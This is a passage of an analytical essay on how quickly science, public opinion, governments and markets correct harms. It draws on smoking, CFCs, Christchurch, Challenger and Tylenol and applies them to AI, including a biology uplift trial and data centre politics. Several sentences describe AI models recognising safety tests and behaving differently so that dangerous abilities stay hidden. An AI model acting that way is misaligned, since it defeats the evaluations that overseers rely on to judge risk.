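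Governments took about as long to respond to smoking as to CFCs, 14 years from the replicated finding on smoking and 13 years from the CFC hypothesis. The evidence on smoking in 1964 was stronger than that on CFCs in 1987, yet it led to much weaker action. American cigarette packets carried a mild warning from 1966, and companies could advertise on television until 1971. The state of the science doesn't explain this difference. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead, while tobacco companies had nothing comparable to offer addicted smokers.

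Even the faster correction, the one for CFCs, did not end the harm quickly, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

### Why AI is harder to study

Doll and his colleagues went on studying the British doctors for fifty years. Cigarettes changed during that time, but smoking in 1971 was much the same as smoking in 1951. An AI company can change a model's behaviour overnight, and two people using the same model on the same day may have different settings, filters and tools. A researcher who finds that a chatbot made its users lonelier has to say which version did so, and the developer can reply, perhaps correctly, that it has since released a better one.

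The developer also holds most of the data. To learn what a chatbot does to people, researchers need to know what it told them and how long they used it, but the complete records are on the company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than a hundred experts, notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Tobacco companies hid their own research, but outsiders could measure smoking and deaths without the companies' help.

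Testing the model directly avoids some of these problems, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

Older studies still have some value. If researchers repeated the same study on each new generation of models, they could see whether the effect was growing, even though each result was out of date. This is easy enough with automated tests but much harder with experiments on people, which take months and need new volunteers each time.

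### A trial that its subject outran

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The fear is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Earlier experiments mostly asked people to find information or write plans, which doesn't show whether they could do the lab work.

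The trial enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

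The five tasks were based on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a type of virus that doesn't cause disease. They also arranged for the AI companies to switch off their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

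Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is very uncertain. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

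The trial was too small because the work was harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had really doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The study therefore falls far short of proving that chatbots don't help.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group 68.8% grew cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis beforehand, so it deserves less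 weight than the main result.

Most participants used Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, or OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models, because these were available for most of the trial. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with four days left. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, which is quick for a trial of this size. But by then Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 had superseded the OpenAI models used in the first six weeks.

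How much this matters depends on what held the participants back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle cells better than text can. Better text from a chatbot might not change that. But the models also often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and newer models could plausibly correct such errors. Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology models already make fewer of them, and warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the newest systems could do.

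The trial also left out two difficult parts of making a real weapon, which are obtaining the materials and combining the steps into one project. Its results therefore don't show how many beginners could finish the whole job, with or without AI.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Several AI companies had already acted before this result appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Like the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol, the companies didn't wait for researchers to settle the question. The trial doesn't show that they were wrong, because it was too small to rule out a large benefit and it tested the models with some of the safeguards removed.

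Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", which is similar to Collingridge's dilemma. A government may entrench rules that don't work or do harm if it acts too early, and may leave people unprotected if it waits for conclusive evidence.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes measures that don't depend on predicting the exact harm. Developers can use several safeguards together, so that one failure isn't enough to cause an accident. Companies can report incidents, which gives researchers data they would otherwise lack. Governments can strengthen power grids and hospitals, which helps whatever causes the next emergency. These measures cost money, so governments still have to decide how much to spend on reducing a poorly understood risk.

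The evidence is much better for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harm from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. Researchers still rely on models, laboratory studies and theory to assess dangers that may come with future AI abilities. Experts dispute how many jobs AI will replace and whether new jobs will make up for the losses. It is also unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security, and how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits people who want biological or chemical weapons. The pace of AI progress to 2030 is uncertain too.

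In 2026, honest researchers have good reasons to disagree about most of the risks in the International AI Safety Report. Late in the dispute over smoking, by contrast, most of the evidence was already available and companies were paying to prolong the debate. But a company that wanted to delay AI regulation could exploit researchers' uncertainty at least as easily as the tobacco industry exploited biased studies.

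### What faster science costs

Models built by the philosopher Kevin Zollman give a reason to expect quick agreement to be less reliable. In these models, scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments, share their results with colleagues, and switch to whichever looks better. If everybody hears everything at once, a few unlucky results can persuade the whole field to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. With fewer connections, some scientists don't hear about the unlucky results and keep testing that treatment. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2015) finds that this result holds only for some settings of the model, mainly when the better treatment is hard to identify. Slowing down communication is therefore not a good general rule, though many AI harms may be hard to identify in the same way.

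A preprint, a paper released before other scientists have formally reviewed it, can save months. Hong and colleagues published their trial this way. In June 2020, British doctors began giving dexamethasone to severely ill COVID patients on the day researchers announced that a large trial had found it saved lives, six days before the preprint appeared. Three months earlier, a French study of 36 patients had made hydroxychloroquine look promising. US regulators authorised emergency use of the drug within days and withdrew the authorisation in June, after better studies found no benefit. Formal review gave no protection, because a journal had accepted the French paper within a day. The important difference was that the dexamethasone trial was large and randomised.

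Government testing institutes can examine a model before its public release, as AISI does. Outside government, METR took only weeks to publish its investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But quick estimates can soon change. Within three months, AISI revised its estimate of how fast AI hacking skills double. AISI's tests are also subject to the evaluation gap, and they measure what a model can do rather than what happens to the people who use it.

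Surveying experts is another way to get an answer without waiting for an experiment. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's ratings and reasons so that they could reconsider their own. The experts estimated that, if governments and companies took no further precautions, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

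Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. It covers both a financial loss of $100 billion and a million deaths, though the loss is much more likely. Experts can also agree and still be wrong. Before the biology trial, specialists and forecasters with good records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. Both forecasts were too high, and the one for the AI group was about five times too high. This is a reason not to treat a survey as a substitute for a trial, though one bad forecast doesn't discredit expert surveys. The Saeri survey wasn't especially quick either, since its results came out in June 2026.

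A standing panel can save time because its members don't have to start from nothing whenever a government asks a question. After the first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, its leaders decided that a yearly report was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They added two shorter updates. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *First key update* (2025) on 15 October, covering capabilities and risks, and the *Second key update* (2025) on 25 November, covering safeguards and risk management.

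The full report takes longer partly because outside specialists review early drafts, and then national nominees, senior advisers, companies and campaign groups comment on a later one. Its 2026 edition came out in February but covered only evidence published before December 2025, so it missed the biology trial that also appeared in February.

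## How quickly does public opinion change what companies and governments do?

Voters can demand action before scientists agree. Under enough public pressure, a government can change the law within a month of a disaster, but a change usually takes a year or more, and often the pressure changes nothing.

Public pressure tends to start with an event such as a massacre or a jump in electricity bills. People hear about it in the news, and some form or change an opinion about what should happen next. Once that opinion threatens votes or sales, someone with the authority to act has to decide what to do, and the decision has to take effect. Companies can move quickly because they don't need anybody's vote. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of its users' protests, and xAI restricted Grok's image generator within weeks of an outcry over fake nudes. A legislature first has to agree on the wording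 of a law, and by then people may have stopped paying attention.

### Attention comes and goes

The economist Anthony Downs described this loss of attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, a problem worries experts but hardly anybody else. Then an event alarms the public, and people are confident that the country can solve the problem if it tries. Next they find out what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes. They get discouraged or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, but the laws and agencies that politicians created when concern was highest stay in place.

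Downs relied on a handful of American examples, including poverty and pollution, and gave no timetable. He thought attention was most likely to fade if a problem hurt only a minority while most people, or a powerful few, gained from its cause. AI fits this description when some translators lose their jobs and everybody else gets free translation.

A short period of public attention can still produce lasting change. About 20 million Americans joined the first Earth Day in April 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened that December. The agency kept enforcing pollution law long after public attention had shifted to the oil crisis.

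### How often does policy follow opinion?

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) looked for every case between 1935 and 1979 in which American pollsters repeated a question and got a significantly different answer. They found 357 such shifts and checked what happened to the relevant policy up to a year after the last poll.

| What the policy did | Cases | Share |
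|---|---|---|
| Moved in the same direction as opinion | 153 | 43% |
| Didn't change | 120 | 34% |
| Moved in the opposite direction | 78 | 22% |
| Unclear | 6 | 2% |

When policy changed at all, it followed public opinion 66% of the time, somewhat more than the 50% expected by chance. When opinion moved by 20 points or more, policy went the same way about 90% of the time.

In some of these cases, governments could have persuaded the public. Page and Shapiro looked at whether opinion or policy had changed first and concluded that opinion influenced policy more than the reverse. But pollsters tend to repeat questions about issues already in the news, so the figures probably overstate how often governments respond to opinion on obscure issues.

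Action by the government also changes what people want next. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In his model,

R = P* − P

where R is the demand for more of a policy, P* is the amount people want and P is the amount they think they have. Suppose people want regulation at 60 on some scale and have 20, so their demand for more is 40. If a new law takes regulation to 40, the demand halves, even though nobody has changed their mind about the right amount.

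Wlezien tested this on American spending. In 1980, 56% of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defence. The government then spent much more, and by the middle of the decade the share had fallen below 20%. The model works only if people notice what the government does, and a military build-up is easier to notice than a technical standard. The model also implies that a well-publicised weak law could satisfy public demand for a strong one.

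### Whose opinion counts?

Page later reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), written with Martin Gilens. They estimated support among people in the middle and near the top of the income scale for 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Once they allowed for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's views made almost no difference. A change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for one that four in five supported.

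Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed Gilens and Page's data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). The middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method can miss real influence by average citizens because their views are so similar to those of the rich.

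Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no influence of their own. That is a fair point, but if the rich dominated, they should have won much more than 53% of the 185 disputes. That is too few cases to say who has more influence, but the results make it hard to believe that the middle class has none.

### New Zealand's four weeks

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He had bought his semi-automatic rifles legally and fitted them with large magazines. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern promised the next morning that the gun laws would change. Six days after the attack, her government used an existing power to make such guns much harder to buy, to prevent stockpiling while Parliament prepared a ban. Parliament passed the ban by 119 votes to 1, and it took effect on 12 April, 28 days after the attack.

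Collecting the banned guns took longer. The police spent until 20 December buying back more than 56,000 of them from their owners, and nobody knew how many were left because New Zealand kept no register of most guns.

Four things made this speed possible. Everybody could see the harm. Its cause was clear, since nobody disputed which weapons the gunman had used. The remedy was ready, because a retired judge, Sir Thomas Thorp, had recommended getting rid of military-style semi-automatics in 1997, and Australia had already shown how to run a buy-back after its own massacre. The government was willing to act, had the main opposition party's support, and needed to pass the law through only one chamber of parliament.

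The United States had most of these conditions after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, and senators had a bill. In April 2013, 54 senators voted for it, but it needed 60 votes.

| | Visible harm | Clear cause | Ready remedy | Willing government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
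| Fake nudes of real people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| New data centres | Yes | Mostly | Yes, refuse permits | Many states and towns, but not the White House |
| AI agents' attack on Hugging Face | To specialists | Yes | Disputed | Some states |
| Job losses from AI | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Divided |
| Loss of control over a future model | Not yet | Not yet | Disputed | Divided |

Fake nudes are the closest match among AI harms, but Congress was still slow to act on them. In October 2023, a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, who then campaigned for a federal law. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it in May 2025, 19 months after the incident. Platforms got another year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

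### What Americans think of AI

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) lists the choices as "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% chose "too slow". The results came out on 8 October.

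ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Of those polled, 66% opposed new data centres in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community. A third saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

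General opinion of AI has moved less than the year's events might suggest. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that 59% of voters in a late January Fox News poll already thought AI was moving too quickly. September's figure was only slightly higher, at 64%, and that poll sampled all adults rather than voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked twice in 2026 whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The share choosing "too little" was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer, which is no significant change.

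Opinion on data centres moved much faster. Between the same two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new ones "in your area" rose by 12 points to 61%. People can see and hear a data centre, and they worry that it will raise their electricity bills. FiftyPlusOne reports that nearly a third of people who supported a local data centre would change their minds if it cost each household $5 a month.

Americans are divided over AI by income, so it matters whose opinion counts. According to The American Prospect's *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (2025), an opinion column, households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do them more good than harm by three to one, while those earning under $50,000 expected more harm by two to one. But in the October 2026 poll, majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

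### Governments acted on the buildings first

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to stop new large data centres, for up to a year. The governor used an executive order, which needs no vote (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The same month, four New Mexico legislators proposed a pause in their state, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". The incoming governor adopted the idea in September and has promised to order a pause on her first day in office (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026).

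Data centres then became a major issue in the midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

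The number of seats AI decided is much less certain. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. But Republicans tend to support data centres, and Newsweek doesn't say what share of those who kept their seats were also boosters. Voters were also angry about the cost of living and Trump.

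The industry's money didn't keep its candidates from losing. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. This doesn't refute Gilens and Page, who studied policies rather than elections. Money may also matter more when fewer people are paying attention. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wanted stricter AI rules, lost a primary in the spring after the industry spent heavily against him.

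Sixteen days after the election, the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election can't be its origin. A sponsor's office estimates that data centres would pay about $35 billion more over ten years than under current policy (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The bill would also speed up permits for power plants and pipelines, which the energy industry wanted. It still has to pass the House, which approved a more industry-friendly version last year (KSL, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*).

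None of this is likely to slow construction much. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that companies will add 121 gigawatts of capacity between 2027 and 2030. A new pause in Texas would delay only about 3 gigawatts of that, because builders have already started about half of the capacity they plan for the first two years. Rystad expects the new payment rules to last longer than the pauses and to deter mainly speculative projects.

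### The models are still waiting

The federal government has done far less about the AI models themselves. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. By 10 September, three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, but on 29 September *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had blamed the lack of consensus partly on Trump's opposition to regulation.

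Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord came quickly, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but it wouldn't count as a response under Liu's test because it created no enforceable duty. The October polls couldn't have prompted it because neither was out yet.

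In the thermostatic model, publicity for the accord could have lowered public demand for a real law. There is no sign of this so far. Two weeks after the signing, two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. But the poll may have come too soon to show an effect, and many respondents may not have heard of the accord.

States have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Both laws came before AI was a major election issue and owed a lot to a few determined legislators, so they are weak evidence of the power of public opinion.

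As of 4 December, members of Congress still hadn't settled which core ideas a federal law should contain, AP found. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend an AI model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be the government's equivalent of a court's interim relief, and it could work much faster than passing a new statute after each incident. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* notes that any bill has to survive Trump's veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

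### Pressure from inside

Employees can see a danger in an AI model before the public has heard of the model. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who said that the main motive for the Senate negotiations in September was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about the technology. AI employees also applied pressure from inside with their letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Companies aren't obliged to act on such a letter, but they know that skilled researchers could leave and are hard to replace.

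Google's employees have shown that protest can change what a company does. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Some resigned, and in early June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025, when employees had less bargaining power and defence work had become more respectable in the industry.

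Employees don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them owned shares they were about to sell and would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed.

### When public pressure goes wrong

Public attention may fade before a legislature can pass a law. In September the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused permits for data centres. He lost the election and lifted the pause two weeks later. According to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, from Energy News Beat, a Texas bill filed on 12 November would set lasting rules, but only from September 2027. Its supporters have to keep their colleagues interested until the session ends in May. In New Mexico, Representative Micaela Lara Cadena worries that late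 converts to a pause will use their support to weaken the rules that follow it.

The public reacts only to harms it notices. A family may notice a higher electricity bill within a month, but it won't notice that an AI model has learned to recognise safety tests. So the public can put a lot of pressure on data centres but hardly any on the models that could do irreversible damage. Pausing construction doesn't replace testing the models, because companies can train and run dangerous ones in the data centres they already have.

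The public can also react quickly to the wrong danger. Days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors, and within months it voted to close the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that air pollution from the extra coal and gas burned instead was killing about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the closures could reply that closing the reactors removed a small risk of a very large accident, but few of the protesters had compared that risk with the harm from burning more coal.

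Campaigns on all sides try to steer public opinion. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that groups spent $173 million on election adverts about data centres, almost all of them negative, and that OpenAI plans to rename the buildings "AI compute campuses". In *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*, the Institute for Energy Research, which opposes many energy regulations, blames China and cites an investigation by X that found 200 China-linked accounts posting about AI and energy. The institute gives no evidence that the accounts changed anyone's mind, and people had plenty of their own reasons to dislike higher bills.

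Finally, people may want a product that harms them or others. In the ABC poll, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, even though most thought it was bad for society. Some of the users who got GPT-4o back had become emotionally attached to it.

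## What do investors and customers correct, and how quickly?

Investors can react to a harm within minutes, and customers can leave within days. They take money away from the company responsible, or threaten to, but only the company can change its product. Its share price can therefore fall almost at once, while fixing the product takes years.

### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rockwell had built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed the ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed that day's trading in the four companies' shares.

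All four companies' shares fell after the news reached traders. So many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. The other three fell by 5% to 9% at their lowest but closed 2% to 3% down. Thiokol closed down 11.86%. The next morning, the *New York Times* reported that nobody had any idea yet what had caused the accident.

| Event | Time after the explosion |
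|---|---|
| The news reached traders | 8 minutes |
| The exchange halted trading in Thiokol | 13 minutes |
| The physicist Richard Feynman showed in public that cold stiffened the boosters' rubber seals | 14 days |
| A presidential commission blamed the seals | 132 days |
| The shuttle flew again | 975 days |

Thiokol lost about $200 million in market value that day. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the accident later cost the company about the same amount, mostly in lost profit from a contract it stopped bidding for. The match is less impressive than it looks, because they chose which costs to count after the fact and assumed a 10% profit margin.

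Investors may have sold Thiokol because it depended more on the shuttle, rather than because they blamed it. James Surowiecki, who had told the story in a popular book, accepted in the comments on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that this might explain part of the difference. Thiokol got 18% of its sales from NASA, compared with 9% to 12% for the others, but according to Maloney and Mulherin, that would account for a fall of only about 4.5%. Still, with only four suspects, a random guess would have been right one time in four. An earlier study of airline crashes, which Maloney co-wrote, provides better support. It also found that investors were good at telling who was at fault. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues, 1996) makes a more cautious claim about Challenger, that investors had singled out Thiokol within days.

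Nobody knows how the traders worked it out. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching that morning because of the cold, and NASA had worried about the seals since 1982. Maloney and Mulherin found no sales that day by the senior people who had to report their trades, but engineers and junior managers didn't have to report theirs.

The people who knew about the seal problem hadn't moved Thiokol's share price before the Challenger accident. There had been no unusual trading in the stock around earlier launches, and the price was slightly up that morning. Investors very quickly blamed Thiokol for the accident, but they did nothing to prevent it, and their selling didn't fix the seals. NASA grounded the shuttles, and Thiokol redesigned the joint.

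A lower share price puts some pressure on a company. It loses money for managers who own shares, makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, and can attract a takeover bid. But a profitable company that doesn't need new capital can put up with a low share price for a long time.

### How an event study works

Most evidence on how investors react to harm comes from event studies, which estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Researchers usually proceed in five steps:

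1. They find the day on which investors first heard the news.
2. They use an earlier, ordinary period to estimate how the share normally moves with the market: expected return = α + β × market return. Here α is the share's average return when the market stands still, and β is how strongly it follows the market.
3. They subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
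4. They add up the abnormal returns over a short window, often from the day before the news to the day after.
5. They average the totals over many events and test whether the average could be due to chance.

Suppose a company is worth $50 billion, α is zero and β is 1.2. On the day the company reports an accident, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4%. Given the market's fall, investors would have expected the shares to fall by 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%, or a loss of $1.4 billion.

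The test in the last step can easily make a result look more certain than it is. Share prices become more erratic around important news, so a researcher who uses an ordinary month to estimate how much they move by chance will underestimate it. The share prices of companies that suffer similar attacks in the same period may also fall together for a shared reason, in which case ten falls are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

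### What cyberattacks and AI incidents cost shareholders

Researchers have done few event studies of AI incidents but many of cyberattacks. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 attacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. On average, a company lost $309 million in value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were greater after severe attacks and when influential outlets reported the attack.

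Companies lost more from the first attack on them than from later ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think companies reform after a first attack, which reassures investors. Investors may also have got used to attacks, in which case they would put less pressure on companies as attacks became routine.

*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) covered the same years and found an average abnormal return of −0.89% over three days. This was highly significant by the usual test, but the average was no longer distinguishable from zero after corrections for volatile prices and for stocks moving together. Companies lost 1.3% on average after data breaches, and health companies lost an average of 5.21% after cyber incidents of any kind. The paper found no significant effect for ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until somebody pays.

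The two studies differ on how sure anyone can be that the average attack matters to investors at all. Celeny and colleagues' caution is better founded, because attacks on similar companies are unlikely to be independent. The studies' estimates of the losses may still be compatible, since $309 million is only 0.3% of the value of a $100 billion company.

Investors may put little pressure on large companies. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 reports of serious incidents that companies had filed with the SEC. Over about a week, shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49% on average, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43%. Block didn't subtract the overall market's movement, so this is weaker evidence than a proper event study. But the leading AI developers are worth far more than $2 billion, so if the pattern is real, investors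 put the least pressure on companies like them.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average abnormal return of −21.04% at five US financial firms that had AI incidents. Five firms are too few for a reliable estimate of what an AI incident usually costs. For example, if four firms had lost 5% each and the fifth had lost 85%, the average would also be −21%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −65% to +23%.

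The five firms also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without AI incidents. The incidents may have caused these problems, or struggling firms may be more careless with AI. Durongkadej and colleagues found that the rest of the industry lost only 0.13% over three days, so investors apparently didn't take the incidents as a warning about banks in general.

A fall in value doesn't show that the company repaired anything. Celeny and colleagues cite one study, by Jensen and Paine, that followed American municipalities after ransomware attacks. The interest rates on their bonds didn't change noticeably within 30 days of an attack, but gradually fell over the next two years, while the municipalities spent more on computing. Jensen and Paine think investors were rewarding better security. If so, the municipalities did make repairs, but over a couple of years.

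### When customers can leave

Customers can punish a company more directly by buying from somebody else. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit". It works well when customers can tell that a product is bad, have an alternative and can switch easily.

In the autumn of 1982, somebody put cyanide in bottles of Tylenol, a painkiller, in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. The deaths were widely reported, and customers could easily switch to other painkillers. Tylenol's market share fell from about 35% to less than 10% within weeks. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled some 31 million bottles in early October and announced tamper-resistant packaging in November. Most of Tylenol's customers came back within about a year.

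NASA was in the opposite position after Challenger. It knew exactly what was wrong with Thiokol's boosters but had no other supplier. In June 1986, 250 members of Congress urged NASA to find one. NASA stayed with Thiokol because switching would have taken longer. Thiokol did $409 million of repair work at no profit and was still making the boosters when the shuttle flew again.

Some evidence suggests that customers leave companies after data breaches. According to a study that Celeny and colleagues summarise, banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost sales. Moving to another bank may protect a customer from the next breach, but it doesn't recover the stolen data.

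A software company that pays to use one developer's AI model can often try a rival's within days, and its programmers will notice if the AI-written code gets worse. But they can't see whether a model behaves differently when it detects a safety test, or whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. If rival models have the same weakness, switching doesn't reduce the danger. Switching also becomes harder as a company builds more of its work around one model.

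Customers may prefer the dangerous product. OpenAI's users, some of whom had become attached to GPT-4o, pressed the company to bring it back. Criminals will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. In such cases, a developer that makes its product safer loses customers.

### Harms that never reach the price

Investors care about harm to other people only if it will cost the company money. That depends on the sales it will lose and on the chance that somebody will make it pay:

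fall in value = lost profits + (chance of having to pay × amount) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

where r is the yearly discount rate and n is the number of years until payment. Suppose an AI product does $1 billion of damage to strangers, who have a 20% chance of winning full compensation in three years. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected payment is worth about $150 million today. If the company loses no customers, its value falls by $150 million, and the other $850 million is missing from the share price. Investors may react within minutes, but they are reacting to what they think a court will do. If they expect no lawsuit to succeed, they have no reason to sell.

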